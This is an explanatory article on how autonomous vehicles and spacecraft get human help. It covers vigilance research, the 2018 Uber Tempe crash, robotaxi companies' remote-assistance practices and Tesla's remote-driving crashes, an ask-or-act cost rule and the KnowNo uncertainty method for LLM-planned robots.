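# Human oversight on call: how autonomous vehicles and spacecraft get help when no one can watch them full time

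## Why some machines cannot have a full-time human watcher

Autonomous vehicles and spacecraft travel for hours, days or months with nobody at the controls, but they still need people for situations their software cannot handle. People can provide dedicated supervision, in which one person watches one machine the whole time it operates, ready to step in. The alternative is on-demand assistance, in which nobody watches the machine and a person responds only when the machine or someone near it requests help.

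Someone at a desk could watch the cameras of a driverless taxi or truck full time, but the company would then pay that person for as many hours as it used to pay a driver. A controller on Earth could monitor a spacecraft on its way to Mars, but would see events minutes after they happened. Any crew on board would be small and have other work to do.

Whether a road vehicle needs a human watcher depends partly on how its level of automation is defined. The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automated). At Level 2, the car controls its own speed and lane position. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the human driver at this level as actively monitoring the system and resuming manual control whenever necessary. At Level 4, an automated driving system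 (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, does all of the driving within set limits of place, road type and weather. If it cannot continue the trip, it should bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A Level 2 car therefore has a dedicated supervisor at no extra cost, because the driver is already in the car. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to supervise it, so its operator has to decide whether to hire someone to do so.

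### The labour arithmetic

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A company with 3,000 driverless vehicles, all in service at all hours and each with its own watcher, would need 3,000 × 4.2 = 12,600 people. If leave, sickness and training take up 15 per cent of paid hours, it would need about 14,800.

Few fleets would run every vehicle at every hour. A vehicle that works 16 hours a day needs 112 hours of watching a week, or 2.8 people, and 3,000 such vehicles would need 8,400. The schedule doesn't change the comparison with a human driver, who also works only while the vehicle does. Each hour on the road takes one hour of labour, whether from a driver in the seat or a dedicated supervisor at a desk. With a supervisor, the company pays that wage on top of the sensors, computers and software. It could still save money if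 supervisors earned much less than drivers, but that seems doubtful for a job that requires taking over a moving vehicle within seconds.

The same arithmetic applies to freight. Cargo needs no attendant, so the driver's wage is the only labour cost to save on the road. Full-time remote watching does not reduce the hours of labour per mile, but it lets watchers change shifts while the truck keeps moving, whereas a lone driver has to stop and sleep. For an expensive truck, those extra hours of use may well be worth having.

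A company may need more staff than the sum suggests. Until 2018 the ride-hailing company Uber tested automated cars from a centre in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors at the centre for 40 test cars, or more than six operators per car. These were development vehicles, and until about five months before the collision each had carried two operators, so a commercial service might manage with fewer. If it watched its vehicles continuously, it would still have to pay people to cover breaks. Uber limited driving to 10 hours and required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours at the wheel.

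In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) asked whether safety-critical work requires one human to supervise each machine at all times. They proposed measuring success by the expected number of vehicles per supervisor. Their test case is a vehicle joining a highway. Software calculates how far the merging vehicle and the vehicles already on the highway could each travel in the next few seconds at full acceleration. A person takes control remotely only if the merging vehicle and at least one other could both reach the merge point in that time.

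Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied this rule to simulated traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties, which they reconstructed from sensor counts for one Wednesday in August 2018. The simulated fleet needed over 99 per cent fewer operators than a service with a supervisor in every vehicle. That figure depends on the large assumption that vehicles never need help with anything except merging. It is still easy to believe that a fleet would need fewer operators than vehicles, since a watcher has nothing to do for most hours of driving.

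### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Even if a company were willing to pay all 12,600 people, it would be paying them to keep watch through those empty hours, which humans do badly.

The first evidence of this came from British aircrews who used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines during the Second World War. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, the radar observers missed more and more signals as a watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he examined the observers' working conditions and then reproduced the main features in a laboratory.

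Shalev describes Mackworth's Clock Test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one equal step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal that the participant had to report. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

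Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but participants who took the break recovered fully. Shalev calls the decline drastic, though *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 per cent after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In one of Mackworth's variations, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, but their performance jumped when a single message after an hour urged them to try harder. In another, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where participants had been warned to expect more signals, but this had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, conclude from Mackworth's work that a rest, a noticeable interruption such as a phone call, or feedback on performance can reduce or remove the decline, while urging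 people to be especially attentive does not.

These findings may not fully carry over to a person watching a driverless car. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a light that comes on, the loss is small, develops quickly and is essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger losses with moving displays, such as Mackworth's clock, to an additional effect of tired eyes, and complained that hardly any of the studies had properly established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Richer tasks may also hold attention better. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reviews experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, in which performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people still missed signals. A street scene is more like those displays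 than like a bare clock face.

Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity (d′) from the observer's criterion (β). Sensitivity is how far apart signals and non-signals appear to the observer, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal. Observers can miss signals because their sensitivity falls or because their criterion rises. Many studies point to a rising criterion, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that the observer stops attending to the display for a while. A supervisor who has stopped attending would not see an odd movement at the kerb, whereas one with a raised criterion would see it but not report it.

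For driverless vehicles, the rarity of signals probably matters more than the half-hour decline in detection. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals come less often. Mackworth's participants saw a signal every couple of minutes, but someone watching a competent ADS might wait months for a real emergency. No laboratory experiment comes close to that wait, so the results may well understate the difficulty.

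### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned these findings into a general argument against leaving people to mind automatic systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks, but its argument applies to road vehicles with little change. Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

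Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but after a long period in which everything has run well, the operator will not notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

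Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use and a takeover is likely to come when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. That takes time to learn, so someone who must act at once has minimal information to go on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant.

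The half-hour limit is stricter than the evidence supports. Mackworth's own experiment found a 10 per cent loss, and Teichner found a smaller one for stationary signals. The rest of the argument does not depend on the limit, because the question about the alarm and the problem of taking over without preparation would remain even if people could concentrate all day. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. One irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

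### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars in Tempe, a modified Volvo sport utility vehicle, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The ADS was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was assigned to provide dedicated supervision. She was to monitor the road and the system with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake.

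NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from vehicle data and an inward-facing camera. The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. It never classified her as a pedestrian, but switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each change, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take control.

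The operator looked down towards her phone about 6 seconds before impact. She looked up with about 1 second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break earlier on the same stretch of road. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

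The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they monitor a system that seldom fails. The investigators drew on research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so their monitoring gets worse as automation improves. On the night of the crash, the ADS had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so Mackworth's half hour does not explain the operator's inattention. A likelier explanation is that she had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

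Uber had also weakened its other safeguards. It had removed the second operator from its cars, its supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage, and it had arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them without driver input.

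When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. These changes are sensible, but the second operator doubles the labour. With two people per vehicle, the fleet of 3,000 would need 25,200 staff.

### Distance, and what on-demand assistance gives up

Paying for attentive watchers would not be enough in space. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a controller on Earth sees a fault only after that delay, and the command to correct it takes just as long to arrive. Astronauts on board are close enough to act, but there are only a few of them, and every hour one spends watching a display comes out of crew time, the working hours that mission planners ration.

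On-demand assistance replaces constant monitoring with human help only when the machine needs it. This costs less and suits people better, because they get a specific problem to solve instead of an uneventful screen to watch. But someone or something must notice that the machine needs help, whether that is the ADS, a passenger, a police officer in the road or an engineer reading a spacecraft's data. At Tempe, the ADS tracked the woman under the wrong labels for more than four seconds and registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Bainbridge's question about the alarm matters even more here, because the software that misjudges a scene may also have to decide whether to call a person.

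Help also comes late, because a person needs time to take control. Hickert and colleagues allowed 5 to 8 seconds for a safe takeover in their work on highway merges. A car at 45 mph covers 330 to 530 feet in that time. If the Tempe car had called a remote operator when it first detected the woman, 350 feet away, the operator would have been ready between half a second before the impact and two and a half seconds after it.

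Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Slower failures leave time for a person to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and wait, as a taxi can usually do by pulling over. A spacecraft between planets cannot do this, because it has to keep itself powered, warm and in radio contact until somebody answers.

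## What happens when a driverless vehicle asks for help

When a driverless taxi stops because its software cannot interpret the road, a person elsewhere can often help with a small amount of information, such as which lane a row of cones closes or whether the taxi may drive on the shoulder this once. This is remote assistance, in which the person sends information or advice but the automated driving system (ADS) still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates.

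Most of the public detail about these arrangements comes from the companies that run them. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who according to Futurism has led the push for more openness, questioned the industry about its remote staff. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Six other companies (Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro) had also sent letters by the end of March. All seven had an interest in making the human role in their systems sound small.

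### From trigger to release

Motional's letter gives the example of a taxi in a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, where congestion or a temporary blockage holds up the lane. The unusual controls are the trigger, the condition that makes a machine request help. The automated driving system (ADS) brings the taxi to a safe stop, contacts Motional's centre in Las Vegas, and sends information about the situation and its own plan for getting through.

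The agent can approve that plan or propose another path. Motional gives the example of two lane changes in a row, which would take the taxi into the outer lane and past the blockage instead of leaving it to wait. The ADS then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it determines that it is safe. If an object is in the path, the taxi stays where it is, whatever the agent advised.

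The ADS sends a plan along with its question, so the agent may only have to judge whether the plan looks acceptable. Bainbridge thought an operator checking a computer's decisions in real time could do no more than this. Motional's agent at least makes the judgment while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE, set out the same sequence in general terms in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* lists the steps as collecting data from the vehicle, recognising a trigger and obtaining the remote assistant's response. Triggers are conditions that exceed what the ADS was designed to handle. In the AVSC's example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary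 lines lead on to the shoulder, where the vehicle normally may not drive. The ADS has read the lines correctly but requests confirmation before doing something the rules of the road ordinarily forbid, so the remote assistant is there more to give permission than to interpret the scene.

When a vehicle asks for help, software assigns the request to a person. According to Waymo's letter, its system picks an available agent who is certified for that type of request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. Tesla's staff monitor a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

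The agent then needs to understand a street they have not been watching. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Comparing the two views should help the agent spot where the software's picture differs from the street. Zoox gives its staff the ADS's visual and audio input and its planned actions. Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin, whereas Tesla's can talk with a rider who has asked for help.

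The technician's screen can be quite plain. In a 2024 New York Times description quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*, a Zoox technician receives a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the display. The technician draws a line with the mouse to send the taxi around a construction zone.

Waymo's agents mostly answer questions. If cones are arranged oddly at a construction site, the car may ask which lane they are meant to close. The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In Waymo's example of a proposed path, a truck needs room to pass on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not usually cross private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets the car use one to get out of the way.

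Waymo told Markey that the ADS gets an answer within seconds, on average. The ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits and resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. For instance, a car behind a stopped van might ask for a path around it just before the van drives off. Waymo also noted in a filing to California's utilities regulator that, even when an agent does help, nobody can be certain in every case that the vehicle needed it to proceed unless an expert reviews each stop. A count of requests therefore overstates how often Waymo's cars depend on a person, though it is hard to guess by how much.

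Every company except Tesla told Markey that its ADS will not carry out an unsafe suggestion. Tesla's letter describes limits on the speed and acceleration of remote commands, but does not mention the ADS rejecting advice. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay what an agent proposes. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

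If the car proceeds, Waymo's agent returns to the pool to wait for a request from any other vehicle and does not monitor the rest of the trip. If advice does not solve the problem, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional's taxi stays in a minimal risk condition while field staff travel to it, and Waymo can send a roadside team to drive the car away manually.

### Seven versions of the same job

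Waymo's agents do not watch any vehicle between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, too few to watch every car. The fleet has grown since then. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas alone in about six months.

Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers. Waymo's head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because a dispatcher monitors the whole flight. Aurora compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The two companies don't disagree on this point, since Aurora's specialists also wait until a truck sends a trigger. They can then offer information or advice, such as about an unusual road closure, but they cannot drive the truck because Aurora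 designed it not to accept remote control of its steering, brakes or accelerator.

Zoox's letter is harder to interpret. Zoox wrote that its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the robotaxis in the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. It did not explain what the monitoring involves. A tactician might see only a map with each taxi's position and status, or might look through a taxi's cameras before it has asked for anything. A tactician who was already looking could notice a taxi that should have called for help and did not. Under Waymo's arrangement, only the ADS or people near the car could notice this.

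May Mobility gives its agents a narrower job. They suggest manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, or approve such manoeuvres when the vehicle proposes them. This is close to the AVSC's shoulder example. Nuro disclosed the least about its design, describing its assistants' contribution only as "limited, structured input".

At an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, a Motional agent may direct the taxi, rather than just suggest, to move or to stop while staff assess the situation, although the ADS still carries out the manoeuvre. Motional told Markey that it does not use "remote assistance operators", because it calls the function remote vehicle assistance. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues had already found in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) that standards bodies, companies, researchers and legislators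 had no common vocabulary for remote human help.

The letters also give some idea of working conditions:

| Company | Where the staff work | Shifts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skills assessments |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes | Multi-day bootcamp, simulations, certification, supervised work with live vehicles |
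| Motional | Nevada | No details | About 60 days, including closed-course practice |
| Nuro | United States | No details | Structured qualification programmes |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Nine hours, staggered around the clock | Certification for each type of request, with recertification every six months |
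| Zoox | Several US centres | No details | Initial training, with more when tools or service areas change |

Aurora's 12 hours seem long compared with May Mobility's 75-minute spells. But Mackworth's findings about tired watchers may not fully apply, because the people answering requests are not watching one display for a rare signal. A request is also the kind of noticeable interruption that Klein and Feltmate found could restore attention. None of the companies gave Markey data on how accuracy changes over a shift.

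Only Waymo described a separate specialist tier. Its Event Response Team consists of its most senior assistants, all in the United States, while about half of its remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. The team responds to collisions, deals with police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing, so agents who handle routine questions do not also have to manage crashes. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately removes the agent's certification and requires remedial training before the agent returns to live work. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time. Motional similarly measures whether agents complete sessions successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve them. These time measures could encourage quick approvals if supervisors gave speed too much weight.

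The work changes as the software improves. Motional reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share had fallen to about 6 per cent by March 2026. The company credits better lane changing and other ways of getting around obstructions. Paths reviewed by humans can also become training data, so an agent's answer may prevent a similar request later.

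These percentages are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the total fell. Suppose that a given amount of driving in 2022 produced 100 interactions, of which 90 concerned static obstacles and 10 concerned other things. If those other 10 still occur, a 6 per cent share means that static obstacles now account for fewer than one interaction, and the total has fallen to about 11. If static obstacles still caused 90 interactions, the others would have had to grow from 10 to 1,410. The first case is much closer to Motional's explanation, but the two percentages are consistent with both. In either case, agents who once spent most of their time on parked trucks and debris now seem to deal mainly with other situations.

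### Advice and control

SAE's 2021 standard, which Bogdoll and colleagues quote, defines remote assistance as a distant human providing information when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, a distant human performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. That task includes detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed.

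The boundary between remote assistance and driving is not always clear. The standard gives classifying an object as an example of remote assistance, but Bogdoll and colleagues point out that classification belongs to the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform itself. Much the same could be said of supplying a path, which counts as assistance even though planning a manoeuvre is part of driving. Waymo's practice also goes beyond the definition, because its ADS sometimes requests context when it could confidently proceed without it. Other tasks, such as checking a cabin for rubbish, have nothing to do with driving.

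A more practical way to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving is by whether a late response is dangerous. The standard sets no real-time requirement for assistance, so a late answer should only delay the passengers, whereas a remote driver who reacts late may hit something. The AVSC therefore does not regard remote assistance as safety-critical, and does not expect assistants to notice a danger and intervene. It also treats remote driving, remote monitoring, customer support and dispatching (choosing destinations and departure times) as separate functions, even if one employee performs several of them.

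Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, welcomed the AVSC document for clearing up this confusion, but he has criticized Waymo's public wording. Waymo says on its help pages that a car "in autonomous mode" is responsible for its own driving at all times. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) accepts that this rules out full remote driving, but doubts that a car is really in autonomous mode when it has to ask a person for help. By SAE's definition it is, because the ADS continues to steer and brake. Koopman's objection is stronger when an agent chooses the path, because a person then decides where the car goes, even though software does the steering.

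Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme against the AVSC's best practice. The auditors examined the training and how it was carried out, and spent several days at a site observing the work. Waymo told Markey that they had also considered whether its agents were providing remote assistance, as defined, or driving remotely. The auditors concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's guidance.

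This is Waymo's own summary of the audit, and the guidance comes from the industry. Aurora, an AVSC member, wrote that it "led the charge" in defining the function. The audit is good evidence for Waymo's claim that its agents do not drive, but weaker evidence that their advice is good, because staff can follow a sound procedure and still give wrong answers. The AVSC has since added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how assistants are trained, qualified and assessed. It appeared in August, so neither the audit nor the letters reflect it.

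Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a member of the Event Response Team could prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo said it had never used this function outside training. It did not explain whether the ADS or the agent would have to stop the car if something got in its way, which would determine whether the agent was driving under the test of timing.

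### Tesla's remote drivers

According to Tesla's letter, its remote staff can advise the vehicle, change its path or destination, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. When they have exhausted every other option, they can take direct control for a limited time. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The system then limits them to 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

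Tesla's reason for using remote driving is that a car stuck in an awkward place can move promptly, without waiting for a company employee or a first responder to reach it. In Bogdoll and colleagues' scheme, a Level 4 vehicle that needs remote driving to recover drops to Level 1 or 2 during the rescue, while one that receives remote assistance stays at Level 4.

These rescues have sometimes gone wrong. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) identified three crashes under remote driving in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for support because the automated driving system would not move forward. The remote driver accelerated and turned left, and the car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked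 for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a car on a dead-end road in Houston went on to a grassy slope while receiving remote support, and the operator trying to recover it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla listed the driver as "Remote" for the first time in its report on that crash.

By October the count had reached five, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises a later Electrek analysis. Both new crashes happened in August. In Dallas, a remote driver moving a car forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remotely driven car touched a dumpster at about 1 mph while passing between it and a utility pole. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

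All five cars hit things that were standing still. The car in Dallas was moving at 0.4 mph, or about 7 inches a second, so a signal delay of a few tenths of a second cannot have made much difference. The remote driver seems more likely to have misjudged the gap or been unable to see it properly. Electrek lists limited awareness of the surroundings and no physical feel for the car among the general weaknesses of remote driving. An adviser looking at the same video might misjudge the same gap, but the car's own sensors might then catch the mistake.

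Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a successful rescue would not generate a crash report. Remote drivers also take over in places where the ADS has already failed, and some of those would be awkward even for a person in the driver's seat. Electrek's comparison with Waymo is a little unfair too. It describes Waymo's 2 mph tool as meant for almost exactly the Houston situation, but Waymo built that tool to clear a lane on a fast road, not to get a car out of a dead end.

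Developers may need more than one policy for stuck vehicles. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes that they choose between the two methods according to where the vehicle operates and which situations it will need help with. A company following this approach might allow brief remote driving to clear a motorway lane, where waiting is dangerous, but send a person to a car that is blocking nobody on a residential street.

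Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take control, so five crashes could be a high or low rate per rescue. Opportunities for remote driving have probably increased with the fleet. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, though some may not be in service.

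## How a system decides when to ask

A driverless taxi facing an odd row of cones can ask a remote assistant and wait, or act on its own reading of the road. Asking takes up the assistant's time and delays the passenger even when the answer is excellent, while acting alone has a downside only if the taxi has misread the road.

### The ask-or-act rule

Comparing the expected costs gives a simple rule. A machine should ask when

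p × L > c + d

The machine should ask for help when p is greater than (c + d) / L, where p is the chance that acting alone causes a harm that help would prevent, L is the size of that harm, c is the value of the human's time, and d is the loss from waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a taxi will scrape a barrier if it misreads the cones, at a cost of $2,000. The assistant's time costs $0.50 and the delay costs $1.50, so asking costs $2. The taxi should ask if the chance of a scrape is above 1 in 1,000. If the mistake would only cause a detour costing $20, the threshold rises to 1 in 10. If it would cause an injury valued at $5 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 2.5 million.

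The taxi can only estimate p. Suppose the true value is 1 in 200 for cones in an unusual pattern, so that acting alone costs $10 on average. If the software estimates 1 in 5,000, it calculates an expected harm of 40 cents and doesn't ask, which costs $8 more on average than asking. For ordinary cones, the true value might be 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected harm 20 cents. If the software estimates 1 in 500, it calculates $4 and asks, wasting $1.80 on average.

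A system has good reason to lean towards asking, because a needless request never wastes more than the $2 it costs, while failing to ask can waste almost any amount if the harm is serious enough. But ordinary scenes are much more common than strange ones. If a fleet passes ordinary cones 5,000 times a day and unusual ones 50 times, needless requests waste $9,000 a day and failures to ask waste $400. At a minute each, the needless requests also take up 83 hours of assistants' time a day, while other vehicles wait.

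Engineers cannot easily check estimates this small. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, showing with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 comparable cases without a failure. Showing that p is below 1 in 2.5 million takes about 7.5 million.

Delay alone can also rule out asking for help. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply from the ground may reach a space robot after the moment for action has passed. For such decisions, designers have to specify beforehand what the robot may do on its own.

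### What sets off a request

Few machines calculate p × L for every decision. Most rely on triggers that stand in for it.

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as calling for help after standing still for 30 seconds with no red light ahead. Engineers can read and test such a rule, and it works even if the software has not detected a problem. However, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) criticises simple alert methods for ignoring how difficult the surroundings are, how well the robot can cope by itself and whether earlier help did any good. It proposes a policy for robots that explore, which learns from past missions when to alert a person, based on the robot's ability to make progress alone and the progress that followed earlier interventions. In simulated and physical user studies, the alerts improved performance and reduced the operators' workload.

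Taking past help into account fits the definition of p, which includes only harms that help would prevent. Calling an operator does not benefit a robot in serious trouble if the operator cannot get it out.

Another trigger is leaving the operational design domain, the places, road types and weather the system was designed to handle. *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports what regulations require when an automated driving system reaches those limits and cannot continue. Once the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, a qualified remote worker must find out why it stopped and either return it to traffic or arrange its removal.

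*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) notes that remote monitoring is not mandatory inside the domain. The ADS therefore has to detect the domain's limits itself. Heavy rain and the edge of a mapped area are fairly easy to detect. SAE's condition for remote assistance, "a situation it cannot manage", is much harder to recognise. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a situation could lead to unreasonable risk, so a vehicle that asks for help only at that point may be asking too late.

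Software can also request help when its models are uncertain or disagree. One model might give two readings of the cones nearly equal probability, or one of three separately trained models might mark a lane closed while the other two mark it open. This method comes closest to estimating p directly. It works well when the models make different mistakes, but poorly when they were all trained on the same data and have the same gap in what they learned.

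In a precautionary confirmation check, the software has interpreted the situation and could act, but requests confirmation first. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's example of the lines leading on to a shoulder is one such check, and Waymo's cars have made similar checks at traffic lights without power. Here p may be low, but the designers consider L high enough to justify the call.

### KnowNo

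*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, an uncertainty trigger with a mathematical guarantee. KnowNo is for robots that follow spoken or written instructions and plan with a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts text. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

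Before the robot starts work, its developers collect example scenarios, 400 in these experiments. In each, the LLM proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The developers mark the right answer. The LLM then assigns a probability to each letter, and the software calculates a score by subtracting the probability of the right answer from 1. A high score means that the LLM gave the right answer a low probability.

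The software sorts the 400 scores and picks one as a cut-off. For a target success rate of 85 per cent, this is the 341st lowest, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list, so it will be at or below the cut-off at least 85 per cent of the time.

On the job, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, an option needs a probability of at least 0.3. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 0.85, the robot keeps only that option and acts. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If the right answer is not among the options the robot kept, the person stops it.

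The 85 per cent is an average over all the example sets that the developers might have drawn, and a particular set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore add a margin. With 400 examples, they have to aim for about 89 per cent to have a 99 per cent chance of drawing a set with which the robot will complete at least 85 per cent of new scenarios.

This holds under several assumptions:

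- The examples and the new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The person always gives the right answer.
- The text that describes the scene to the LLM is accurate.
- The robot can physically carry out the action it chooses.

The LLM's probabilities do not have to be accurate. A poor model produces a looser cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. Accuracy is needed only to guarantee that KnowNo also keeps the average number of remaining options as small as possible.

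In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the LLM gave the right answer at any step. The guarantee then covers the entire task.

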